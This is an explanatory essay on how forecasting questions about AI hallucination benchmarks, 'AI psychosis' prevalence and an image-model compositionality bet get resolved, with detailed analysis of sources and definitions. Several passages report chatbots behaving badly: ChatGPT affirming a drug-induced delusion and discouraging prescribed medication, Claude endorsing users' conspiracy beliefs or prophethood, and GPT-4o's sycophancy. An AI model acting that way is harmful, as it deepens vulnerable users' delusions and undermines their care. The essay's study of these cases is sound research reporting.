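Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering and setting the penalty for errors to match. Call the required confidence t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model that believes it has a probability p of being right can then expect the following score from answering:

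Expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% confident has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% confidence, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. The AA-Omniscience net score subtracts one point for each error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

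The 2026 paper tested the effect of stating the scoring rule in the prompt. When the rule was not stated, GPT-5-mini got 20.8% of SimpleQA questions wrong and abstained on 63.2%. When the prompt stated that only fully correct answers would earn credit, it got 76.7% wrong and abstained on 1.5%. Its accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. A forecasting question about the model's error rate that named the benchmark but not the prompt would have two defensible answers, 21% and 77%.

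This is good evidence that models adjust their guessing to the scoring rule they are given. It is weaker evidence that accuracy benchmarks cause hallucinations in ordinary use, because the researchers did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them.

They also showed why a developer might hesitate to release a more careful model. They had each model answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%. If a forecasting question used 70% accuracy as its threshold for "fixed", removing two-thirds of the false answers would have changed its outcome from yes to no.

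Kalai and colleagues' preferred remedy is to change how popular benchmarks are scored, because developers pay less attention to specialised hallucination tests. They quoted the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which said such tests "have struggled to gain traction". The tests may now be getting more attention, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had sections on both Vectara's leaderboard and AA-Omniscience.

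### When the test changes

In late 2025, Vectara replaced its 1,000 test articles with a set of more than 7,700. Many of the new articles are longer, up to 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words), and about half are complex texts, such as an extract from a technical manual for an electronic device. Vectara also reworded the prompt, and it reported that hallucination rates among the top models were "much higher than before". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25.

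Suppose someone had written the question "Will GPT-5 have a hallucination rate below 5% on Vectara's leaderboard on 31 December?" in the summer of 2025. After the leaderboard switched to new articles, the answer was no, whatever GPT-5 had scored on the old ones. A trader could have predicted the model's behaviour perfectly and still lost. This is source drift, and Metaculus's policy of replacing a defunct source with an equivalent wouldn't clearly help, because the leaderboard still existed under the same name. Honouring the question's intent would require a late-December score on the old articles.

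The judge can change as well. A copy of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* from August 2025 ranks models using version 2.1 of the detection model and refers readers to an older leaderboard for rankings by version 1.0. A separate leaderboard uses a different judge, FaithJudge, which is given examples of annotated summaries before it rates a summary. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates of 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.85% for GPT-4o. Since the code for FaithJudge is on Vectara's GitHub page, a carelessly worded question about "Vectara's hallucination leaderboard" could refer to either leaderboard.

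In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy. Most models' net scores fell, and the company warned that this did not mean the models had become worse. Removing easy questions affects some measures more than others. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions in the earlier example were removed because both models answered them correctly. Model B would then have 60 right answers, 12 wrong answers and 8 abstentions. Its wrong answers would rise from 12% to 15% of all questions, and its net score would fall from 68 to 60. Its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate would stay at 60%, because that rate excludes correct answers.

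Artificial Analysis made the revision fairly easy to follow by showing each model's old and new net scores together. It also publishes some of the questions, and scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models. A resolver who doubted a published score could therefore estimate the right one by running the public questions. Vectara keeps its articles private, which makes it harder to train models on them but also prevents outsiders from checking a result.

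These changes are most likely when a forecaster needs the test to stay the same. Vectara changed its articles because the best models had bunched at the top of the leaderboard, and Artificial Analysis dropped questions that most models could answer. A question about whether hallucinations are "fixed" needs a threshold close to a perfect score, and as models approach it, the benchmark's owner has good reason to introduce a harder test.

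SimpleQA also has a successor, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions produced at Google. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found wrong reference answers, repetitive questions and an uneven choice of topics in the original. The new benchmark has two headline scores. Google uses the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean (a kind of average that stays close to the lower number) of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted questions. The research group Epoch AI runs the same test but reports plain accuracy because it is easier to interpret, as explained on its *SimpleQA Verified* page. Model A would score 70.6 by Google's method and 60 by Epoch's, so a forecasting question that required "at least 70 on SimpleQA Verified" would resolve differently depending on which score the resolver used.

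A published number can also be wrong. Early in 2026, a page from Artificial Analysis listed Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%. In the original paper, the model had 36% accuracy and a net score of 4.8, which implies a rate of nearly 50%. The zero was probably a data or display error, but it could have led a question on whether any model would get below 1% to resolve yes. By the spring, Artificial Analysis showed Grok 4.20 with the lowest rate, at 17%.

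### Whether the tests measure hallucination

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. An intelligence test that mostly rewarded fast reading would have little construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a team of 29 experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark articles defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

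One way to check validity is to see whether tests of the same property agree more than tests of different properties. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge to some degree.

Hallucination benchmarks don't obviously pass this check. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on about 28% of SimpleQA, had an AA-Omniscience hallucination rate of 88%, and hallucinated in 13.6% of Vectara's summaries. Much of the gap between these rates comes from different questions and denominators, so the model's rankings are more informative. Gemini 3 Pro had the best accuracy of the four models in the SimpleQA experiment and the best AA-Omniscience net score of its generation, yet 25 models beat it on Vectara's leaderboard. One model doesn't establish a pattern, but remembering facts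 and sticking to a document may well be separate skills. If so, no single score can show whether "hallucination" has been fixed.

Accuracy on short questions also may not predict accuracy in long answers, which many people want from a chatbot. Wei and colleagues left this question open when they published SimpleQA. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions separately and as parts of a longer request. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it directly, then get it wrong in an account of his life. The researchers found systematic mismatches of this kind, as well as runs in which one wrong answer made another more likely. A model could therefore score near-perfectly on SimpleQA and still make frequent errors in biographies and reports.

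The usual reply is that a forecasting question needs a measure people can agree on, even a poor one. Wei and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks, writing that a single number can be very useful "even if it is imperfect". Traders who know that a market depends on SimpleQA can study past scores, estimate the rate of improvement and bet on the same thing, without having to guess how SneakySly will judge the question in 2028.

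This is a good reply for settling bets, provided the measure really is fixed. AdamK's rule would need to name the original 4,326 questions, the prompt, the grader, whether the model may search the web, and who runs the test. Including those details in the criteria would remove most of the disagreements described above. The market would then give a reliable forecast of a SimpleQA score, but its headline question would still be whether hallucinations would be "a fixed problem".

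## Forecasts about AI psychosis

Psychosis is a serious loss of contact with reality. People with psychosis usually have delusions, which are beliefs they keep despite contrary evidence, and some have hallucinations, which are perceptions with no external cause, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. (A chatbot's false statements are also called hallucinations, but they are unrelated.) In 2025, journalists described people who had developed delusions during long exchanges with chatbots, and "AI psychosis" became the popular name for this.

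Anyone forecasting how many people will develop AI psychosis needs to know what counts as a case, and clinicians haven't settled that. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) use the term when sustained chatbot use accompanies "the emergence or intensification of delusional beliefs". They call the term provisional and say it does not correspond to any existing diagnosis.

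In *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) also treat AI psychosis as a working construct. They suspect that the reported cases include people with a psychotic illness whose delusions happen to be about AI, vulnerable people who became psychotic under stress related to AI, and people whose psychosis belongs to a mood disorder such as mania. Others may have odd ideas that a flattering chatbot has strengthened, without being psychotic. Existing reports don't reliably separate these groups.

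Many specialists find the term "AI psychosis" misleading but are concerned about what it describes. When the Society of Digital Psychiatry surveyed its members in early 2026, about 62% of respondents chose "misleading, but concerning" and only about 9% called AI psychosis overblown, according to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*.

Popular use of the term is broader than any of the clinical definitions. The summary of the American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) describes its subject as "AI-induced psychological harm", which could include loneliness or dependence. When Scott Alexander asked his blog readers about cases they knew of, some described people who treated an AI like a romantic partner.

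Alexander also points out a difficulty in the clinical concept. Psychiatrists generally don't call a belief delusional if the person's culture or community shares it. A thousand people who pick up the same conspiracy theory on social media therefore don't count as psychotic, but they might if each had developed a different strange theory with a chatbot.

### Which name will stick

A small Manifold question, *What will be the established name for AI-fueled psychosis*, is only about what people will call the condition, so it doesn't need to define it. Its creator will resolve it if popular culture seems to have "mostly converged on a single term", and warns that this will be "a vibes-y resolution". The creator will look at news articles and popular posts on X and Reddit, and will give commenters time to argue for rival terms.

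In November 2025, the market gave a 48% chance that no term would be established by the end of 2026. It gave "AI-induced psychosis" 28%, "AI parasitism" 5% and "Cyberpsychosis" 3%. Only ten people had traded, using a total of 244 mana.

The list of answers did not include plain "AI psychosis", although Olisaeloka and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the term had gained traction among clinicians, researchers and the public. If the market's author agreed, they could resolve it to "Other", which stood at 6%, or treat "AI psychosis" as short for "AI-induced psychosis". A trader could reasonably object to merging the two, because Tong and colleagues deliberately use the longer name, which they consider more precise. The market's author could also decide that no term has won, since some clinicians prefer "AI-associated psychosis". A psychiatrist quoted in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs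 can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* uses that name because nobody knows how the psychosis and the chatbot use are related.

Even so, author judgement works better here than in SneakySly's market on hallucinations. The author has to judge how people talk, which anyone can observe, rather than who is ill. A missing answer on a list is also fairly easy to fix. But the market price doesn't show how common the condition is or whether chatbots cause it.

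### When one study is enough

The other Manifold question, *Will there be at least one peer-reviewed study correlating AI usage*, has much more precise criteria. It resolves yes if, before the end of 2028, a study in an academic journal finds a statistically significant association between greater use of generative AI chatbots and worse mental-health symptoms. A survey at a single point in time is enough, and the study doesn't have to show that chatbots cause the symptoms. Preprints and news articles don't count, and a retraction disqualifies a study.

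The question's author names two 2025 papers as examples of qualifying sources. One linked students' depression to using chatbots for companionship, and the other linked problematic ChatGPT use to psychological distress. If those papers qualify, the answer was already yes when the author wrote the question. The market still stood at only 91% in October 2025, with seven traders. They may have worried about retractions, or seen little point in tying up mana until 2028 for a small gain.

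The criteria would be easy to meet even if chatbot use had no connection with mental health. Suppose 100 independent teams tested for a connection, using the usual 5% significance threshold. Each would have about a 2.5% chance of finding a positive association by luck, and the same chance of finding a negative one. The chance that at least one team found a positive association would be 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%.

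A yes resolution can be based on a study like *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026), which was published after the question opened. Buck and Maheux surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The final sample had 952 people, 846 of whom had used generative AI. Each person answered a 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences that can precede psychosis and the distress these caused.

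People who used chatbots several times a day had an average distress score of 21.8, compared with 12.7 for less frequent users. Buck and Maheux treated a score of 20 or more as a sign of elevated risk, though only a clinician can confirm that someone is at high risk. In the elevated-risk group, 22% of the AI users used chatbots several times a day, versus 10% in the low-risk group.

This satisfies the Manifold criteria. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, the difference was statistically significant, and depression and anxiety are only examples of symptoms in the question. But Buck and Maheux found no significant difference between people who had ever used generative AI (average 13.9) and those who never had (13.1). People at elevated risk also did not have significantly longer sessions. Results like these don't affect how the Manifold question resolves, because one positive association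 is enough.

The survey also cannot show whether frequent chatbot use worsens symptoms, whether people with symptoms turn to chatbots more often, or whether something else causes both. A trader on Manifold made the same point about mental health in general. Someone going through a divorce or a job loss may spend hours talking to a chatbot because they can't get enough emotional support elsewhere.

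Buck and Maheux also asked directly about delusion-like experiences. A quarter of the elevated-risk group agreed that AI had shown them how others were trying to control their actions, compared with 6% of the low-risk group. Other items are harder to interpret. About 31% of the elevated-risk group and 15% of the low-risk group agreed that AI is basically a way for powerful people "to control the world", but some of them may have meant this as a political opinion.

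People who worry about AI psychosis want to know whether chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. The outcome of the Manifold question gives people convinced either way no reason to change their minds, because both sides should expect at least one correlational study by 2028 and so forecast a probability close to 100%.

A more informative question would be whether a study that follows people over time will find more first episodes of psychosis among heavy chatbot users than light users, after accounting for the symptoms they had at the start. The two would disagree about how likely that result is. Such a study would take years, though, and the researchers could still fail to measure other differences between heavy and light users.

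### Four attempts to count cases

Resolving a forecast about how common AI psychosis is requires a number. Four sources published between 2025 and 2026 provide one, but each counts something different.

Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* reports the results of Alexander's 2025 survey of his readers. He did not tell them the topic beforehand, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to respond. He asked whether they or anyone among their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. Of the 4,156 people who responded, about 1.7% said yes, and together they reported 77 cases.

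To turn this into a rate, Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 such people in their life, or 623,400 in total. Dividing 77 by 623,400 gives about 1 in 8,100. He treated this as a yearly figure because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

He checked the method by asking how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers implied 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, close to the known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. This is good evidence that 150 contacts is a sensible assumption, but weaker evidence that the psychosis estimate is accurate, because people know their friends' names but may not know if a friend has delusions. The respondents also decided for themselves what counted as AI psychosis.

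Of the 77 cases, 66 came with descriptions clear enough for Alexander to classify:

| Alexander's classification | Cases |
|---|---|
| Not really psychotic | 6 |
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but major risk factors such as drug use | 19 |
| No known risk factors, and now has strange ideas but is mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factors, and now fully psychotic | 6 |

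The last group contains six of the 60 cases left after removing those that did not seem psychotic. Alexander therefore put the strict yearly incidence at a tenth of the loose one, or 1 in 100,000. With only six cases, chance alone could make this estimate wrong by a factor of two or more. He offered his figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, and he knew of no other attempt to count cases at the time.

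OpenAI searched its users' conversations instead. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". OpenAI was assessing its own product, and outsiders cannot check the conversations behind the estimates. The estimates also include mania and people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT.

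OpenAI warns that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. When a condition is rare, even a low false positive rate can greatly inflate the measured rate. If 200 of a million users showed real signs of psychosis or mania, a system that caught all 200 and wrongly flagged 0.05% of the others would flag about 700 people, or 0.07% of users, when the true rate was 0.02%. OpenAI gives no error rates for its system, so nobody can correct its reported figure in this way. The company also says that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, so questions about them risk source drift.

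For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson and colleagues (2026) searched doctors' notes in the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. According to the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, they looked for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded irrelevant records and patients without psychosis.

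Three raters read the notes of the remaining 73 patients. They classified 28 as having AI psychosis and 17 as having had neutral interactions with AI. The other 28 had delusions about AI, with no sign in their notes that they had used a chatbot. The raters agreed 86% of the time. The 28 cases of AI psychosis amount to 0.013% of the mental health patients, or about 1 in 7,700, over nearly three and a half years.

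Psychiatric notes probably miss many cases of harm from chatbot use. Researchers in Denmark who searched such notes found 38 patients with harmful effects, including delusions and self-harm. One of the researchers, Søren Østergaard, says in PsyPost's *AI and mental health* that they are "only seeing the tip of the iceberg". Doctors there did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the notes mention them only when a patient brought them up.

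Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used AI models to grade 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "reality distortion potential", on a scale from none to severe (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026). The models graded 0.076% of the conversations severe, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them, or that they really were prophets.

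The "severe" grade applies when the chatbot confirms a delusional belief, but also when it gives fabricated information, which could happen to a healthy user, so the grade doesn't measure psychosis. The word "potential" means that the researchers were grading what a conversation could do to a user's beliefs. They looked separately for signs that users had adopted a distorted view, such as acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, because people may act on bad advice without returning to say so.

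Over 95% of the AI grades were within one level of a human's grade. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it would count as a match if a person graded a conversation moderate and the AI graded it severe. A rate based only on severe conversations could therefore be quite sensitive to the grader's threshold for "severe".

Tangermann's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* presents these results as a measure of AI psychosis. It says that 1 in 1,300 conversations "led to reality distortion", but later notes that the researchers measured the potential for harm, not confirmed harm. A resolver who read only the headline would take the study's figure as a rate of AI psychosis, which the researchers never claimed to have measured.

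### Putting the figures on a common base

Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its estimate. The table applies the rates to a population of that size where appropriate.

| Source | Unit counted | Rate | Among 800 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, loose | People, per year | 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 a year |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict | People, per year | 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 a year |
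| OpenAI | Users with possible signs, per week | 7 in 10,000 | 560,000 a week |
| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients, over 40 months | 1.3 in 10,000 | Not convertible |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations | 7.6 in 10,000 | Not convertible |

Alexander's loose estimate and OpenAI's figure could both be right, even though OpenAI's count for one week is seven times his count for a year. Alexander's respondents reported people whose trouble they blamed on AI, while OpenAI counted anyone whose messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, including people who had been ill for years.

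Converting OpenAI's weekly figure into a yearly one also requires knowing how many of the same people appear each week. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week, and about 29 million if they were different people every week. Neither extreme is realistic, but the published figure is compatible with anything in between. Even a correct yearly total would not be an incidence, which counts only new cases.

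The Vanderbilt rate has the wrong denominator for estimating how many chatbot users are affected. People in mental health care are more likely to have psychosis than chatbot users in general, and many of them may never have used a chatbot. Multiplying 0.013% by 800 million is therefore unreliable, even though the result, 104,000, is close to Alexander's loose estimate. Researchers would need to know how many of the 215,712 patients had used a chatbot.

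Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential. That is 532,000 a week, which is close to OpenAI's 560,000 people only by coincidence, because the 100 million is an assumption and the estimate counts conversations, not people. One person who discussed a conspiracy in 50 conversations over a week would count 50 times. Claude's users may also differ from ChatGPT's, since about 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, where these problems were rare.

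### Onset, worsening and cause

The verb in a forecasting question can matter as much as the denominator. "Develop AI psychosis" suggests that someone was well and became ill. The definition used by Olisaeloka and colleagues also includes people whose existing delusions got worse, and there may be many more such people. In Alexander's survey, 19 of the 60 people had a psychotic illness before using AI.

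Doctors' records do not neatly separate the onset of psychosis from its worsening. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 61% of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, which suggests onset. But the raters also classified the chatbot's role as a catalyst that sets off new symptoms, an amplifier that worsens existing ones, a co-author of the delusion, or its object. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) attributes these categories to the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors. The raters chose amplifier in 64% of the cases and object in 21%, and they rarely chose catalyst.

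So at least some patients in their first episode must already have had symptoms when the chatbot made things worse. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that the early stages of psychosis are confusing, and that people turn to AI because they are "hungry for answers". A resolver would get 17 cases by counting first episodes, but at most four by counting only new symptoms set off by a chatbot.

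*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case that shows how hard it can be to classify even a well-documented patient. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the following week he hardly slept, became convinced that his brain had been perfected, and talked at length with ChatGPT. It told him "You're not crazy" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed. He recovered after treatment in hospital.

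Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. Alexander would presumably have classed the man as having major risk factors, and so counted him in the loose estimate but not the strict one. OpenAI's system might well have flagged his messages, whatever the cause. The Vanderbilt raters could have called ChatGPT an amplifier and recorded a case of AI psychosis. Some of his conversation would also fit Anthropic's description of severe reality distortion potential.

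Nobody can observe what would have happened to him without ChatGPT. According to *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review of possible mechanisms, no reported case has established that a chatbot caused delusions. A single case could hardly prove causation, so this doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. In this case, ChatGPT could plausibly have prolonged his illness by advising against medication, even if the drugs started it.

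The timing of the cases is also only suggestive. Doctors documented 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy (excessive agreement with its users). About 57% of the study period fell after that date, so a constant rate would have produced about 16 cases after it. GPT-4o's behaviour could explain the excess, but so could increases in chatbot use and in doctors' awareness of the problem.

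A question that counts every psychotic episode in a chatbot user would mostly measure how many people use chatbots. Suppose 3 in 10,000 people (an invented figure) have a first episode of psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Then 800 million users would have 240,000 first episodes a year even if chatbots caused none of them.

### Resolving a sample question

These differences determine how an ordinary-looking forecasting question resolves: "Will more than 1 in 10,000 chatbot users develop AI psychosis in 2027?" Suppose the question's author names no source, and all four groups repeat their work in 2027 and get the same results.

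With Alexander's survey, the outcome depends on rounding. The question requires more than 1 in 10,000, which his unrounded estimate of 1 in 8,100 meets but his published figure of 1 in 10,000 does not. On his strict definition, the estimate is a tenth of the threshold, so the answer is no.

Anyone who counted "possible signs" as psychosis could confidently resolve the question as yes using OpenAI's figure of 7 in 10,000. A resolver who read "develop" as requiring new cases would object that the figure includes people who were already ill, and could annul the question as ambiguous.

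The Vanderbilt figure of 1.3 in 10,000 is just above the threshold, but it covers about 40 months. The 28 cases work out to roughly 0.4 in 10,000 patients a year, which would resolve the question as no. A careful resolver would use neither number, because the study is about patients rather than the chatbot users specified in the question.

Anthropic's 7.6 in 10,000 is the highest of the four figures, and a trader could cite Tangermann's headline to present it as a rate of AI psychosis. It should not count, since the question is about people and the figure is a rate per conversation. A resolver could therefore reach yes, no or annulment without misquoting any source.

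The question's author could prevent most of this by choosing one source and copying its definitions into the criteria. A question based on the Vanderbilt study might ask whether the same search of the hospital's 2027 records will find more than ten first-episode psychosis patients whom raters classify as having AI psychosis. The study found 17 in about 40 months, or roughly five a year, so ten would be about double that rate. The author would also need to specify how the question resolves if nobody repeats the search.

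That question also has a weakness. Sheffield recommends that psychiatrists start asking patients how they use AI, and Olisaeloka and colleagues want this to become routine when someone first shows signs of psychosis. If Vanderbilt's doctors follow this advice, their notes will contain more cases of AI psychosis even if no more people become ill.

The same notes allow a partial check. Alongside the 28 patients with AI psychosis, the raters found 17 patients with psychosis whose interactions with AI were neutral. If doctors asked about chatbots more often, they should find more patients of both kinds, and probably more neutral ones, since those patients are the least likely to mention a chatbot unasked. The author could therefore require that the number of AI psychosis cases rise and that their share of all patients with documented chatbot use, currently 28 of 45, not fall. The question might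 then resolve no in a year when cases had increased, but a yes would be harder to explain by better record-keeping alone.

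## The bet on whether image models understand composition

In June 2022, Scott Alexander and Vitor, a commenter on his blog, bet $100 on whether, by June 2025, AI models would be able to draw five scenes with details such as a fox wearing lipstick. It should be easier to agree on whether a picture shows such a detail than on whether a chatbot contributed to a patient's delusions, which psychiatrists can disagree about.

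They were arguing about compositionality, the ability to combine parts into a whole as a description specifies. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written prompts. When Alexander asked it for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew most of the shapes and colours but did not combine them as described. He expected a few months of research to fix such problems. Vitor thought they came from the lack of "an actual internal world model", and that truly solving them looked "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

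### The terms

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out what Alexander proposed. On 1 June 2025, they would take the best image model available, with Alexander choosing which one that was, and ask it for:

- a stained glass scene set in a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat wearing a top hat
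- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render in which an astronaut in space is holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer who is standing in a cathedral and holding a red basketball

The model would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would judge.

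Each image has to meet a strict standard, but a model can pass while getting most images wrong. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting any given image right. The chance that at least one of ten images is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the chance that this happens for three or more of the five prompts is about 77%. Such a model would therefore probably win the bet for Alexander.

Soon after agreeing to the bet, Vitor wrote in a comment on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, that counting only the best image made the task too easy, but that he wouldn't withdraw over it. He saw the bet as a way to state an intuition so that it could turn out false, and to make it harder for anyone to change the criteria later, not as a scientific test.

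### A victory claimed and withdrawn

Alexander announced in September 2022 that he had already won. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* reports results from two Google models, Imagen and Parti. Imagen did not generate people, so he replaced them with robots in the prompts. He counted three successes for Imagen, on the cat, the llama and the basketball. Parti had two successes within the limit of ten attempts and produced a third correct picture on its eleventh.

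He judged DALL-E 2 more strictly than Imagen. He failed DALL-E 2 on the farmer prompt because its farmer stood in front of the cathedral, and admitted he was being "unkind". But he passed Imagen's farmer, a robot in a little hat, because he thought the switch to robots had made that prompt harder. The bet's terms also set the test for June 2025 and had no rule for an early win.

Whether the judge accepted robots in place of humans could have decided the result by itself. Four of the prompts include a woman, a man, a child or a farmer, so a judge who insisted on humans could have passed Imagen on the astronaut prompt at most.

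Vitor did not concede. Under the terms, Gwern should then have ruled, but Edwin Chen stepped in. His company, Surge AI, employs people to rate the output of AI models. Surge AI first showed its raters the pictures and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned lipstick, a farmer, a cathedral or a bell on the llama's tail. Several said the fox was standing on the astronaut's hand. The company's own writer had missed this because they expected to see the astronaut holding the fox.

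Ten raters then judged the pictures with the prompts in front of them. Nine accepted one of the cat pictures, although nobody guessing the prompt had described a factory. They split five to five on the best llama picture, partly over whether the globe at the llama's rear was a bell. They rejected the pictures for the other three prompts, and most of the basketballs looked orange to them. Imagen therefore passed one prompt if a picture needed a majority and two if half the raters were enough. The bet's terms were written for a single judge, so they didn't specify how many raters had to agree.

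Surge AI also asked 20 raters to compare Imagen with DALL-E 2. The raters preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, including the one about the farmer. Alexander's scores of three for Imagen and zero for DALL-E 2 had made the gap between the models look much wider.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 245*, Alexander accepted that most people saw one or two matches instead of three. He retracted his claim, and the bet resumed.

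### Ninety per cent, "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction"

That December, a forecasting contest based on Alexander's blog included a question about the bet. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) ended with the words "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", which made Chen the judge for forecasters, though Gwern still judged the bet itself. Eighty-five people made forecasts, and the community prediction was 90%.

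The question resolved no. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) reports that five raters judged 50 images from each model. Midjourney got none right. DALL-E 3 got nine of its ten cat images and two of its ten farmer images right, but none of the others. Resolving yes required a correct image for each of three different prompts, and DALL-E 3's 11 correct images came from only two.

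Two astronaut pictures came close. In one, the fox wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but people who described the picture without knowing the prompt saw a cherry or a tongue where the lipstick should have been. If Chen had accepted either picture, DALL-E 3 would have had its third success and the question would have resolved yes.

He was more forgiving about the basketball. He passed two of the farmer images, although he remarked that even the red balls "could have been more obviously red". DALL-E 3 would have had one success under a judge who was stricter about colour and equally strict about the fox, and three under a judge who was relaxed about both.

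### What one miss can show

A 90% forecast on a question that resolves no has a Brier score of 0.81, which is very poor. But even a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong about one in ten of the things she considers 90% likely. If she gives 90% to ten unrelated questions, she has a 65% chance of missing at least one. Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022) had 50 questions, and one of them isn't enough to judge the crowd's calibration.

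The miss is still weak evidence of overconfidence. A no would have been five times as likely if the right probability of a yes were 50% rather than 90%.

Chen's strictness is one possible explanation, since one lenient decision about the fox would have reversed the result. But his raters' 2022 verdicts were already public when the question opened, so forecasters could have seen how strict they were. In the same article, Surge AI predicted that future models would "soon get these 5 prompts right", which may have encouraged people to forecast yes.

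The models may also have improved less than forecasters expected. No reasonable judge could have passed DALL-E 3 on the llama or the raven, because it never put the bell near the tail or the key on the bird. Chen also tested only two models, and another might have done better. A second question about the same images, with a different judge, would have helped separate disappointment with the models from disagreement with Chen.

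Manifold's version of the question stood at 62%, according to Alexander, and one trader responded to the verdict with "Are you kidding me?" A forecast of 62% has a Brier score of 0.38 when the answer is no, less than half the Metaculus penalty. In Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a list of markets from the same series, this one still shows 62% after resolution, while every other market is at 17% or below, or 90% or above. Traders in most of the other markets could look up what had happened, but here they had to guess what Chen would think of DALL-E 3's pictures, even though they could see the pictures themselves.

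### GPT-4o and the colour of a ball

In late 2024, Alexander thought Imagen 3, a newer Google model, had reached three out of five. He tried to get a ruling from Chen but couldn't contact him, so he let the bet run to its deadline.

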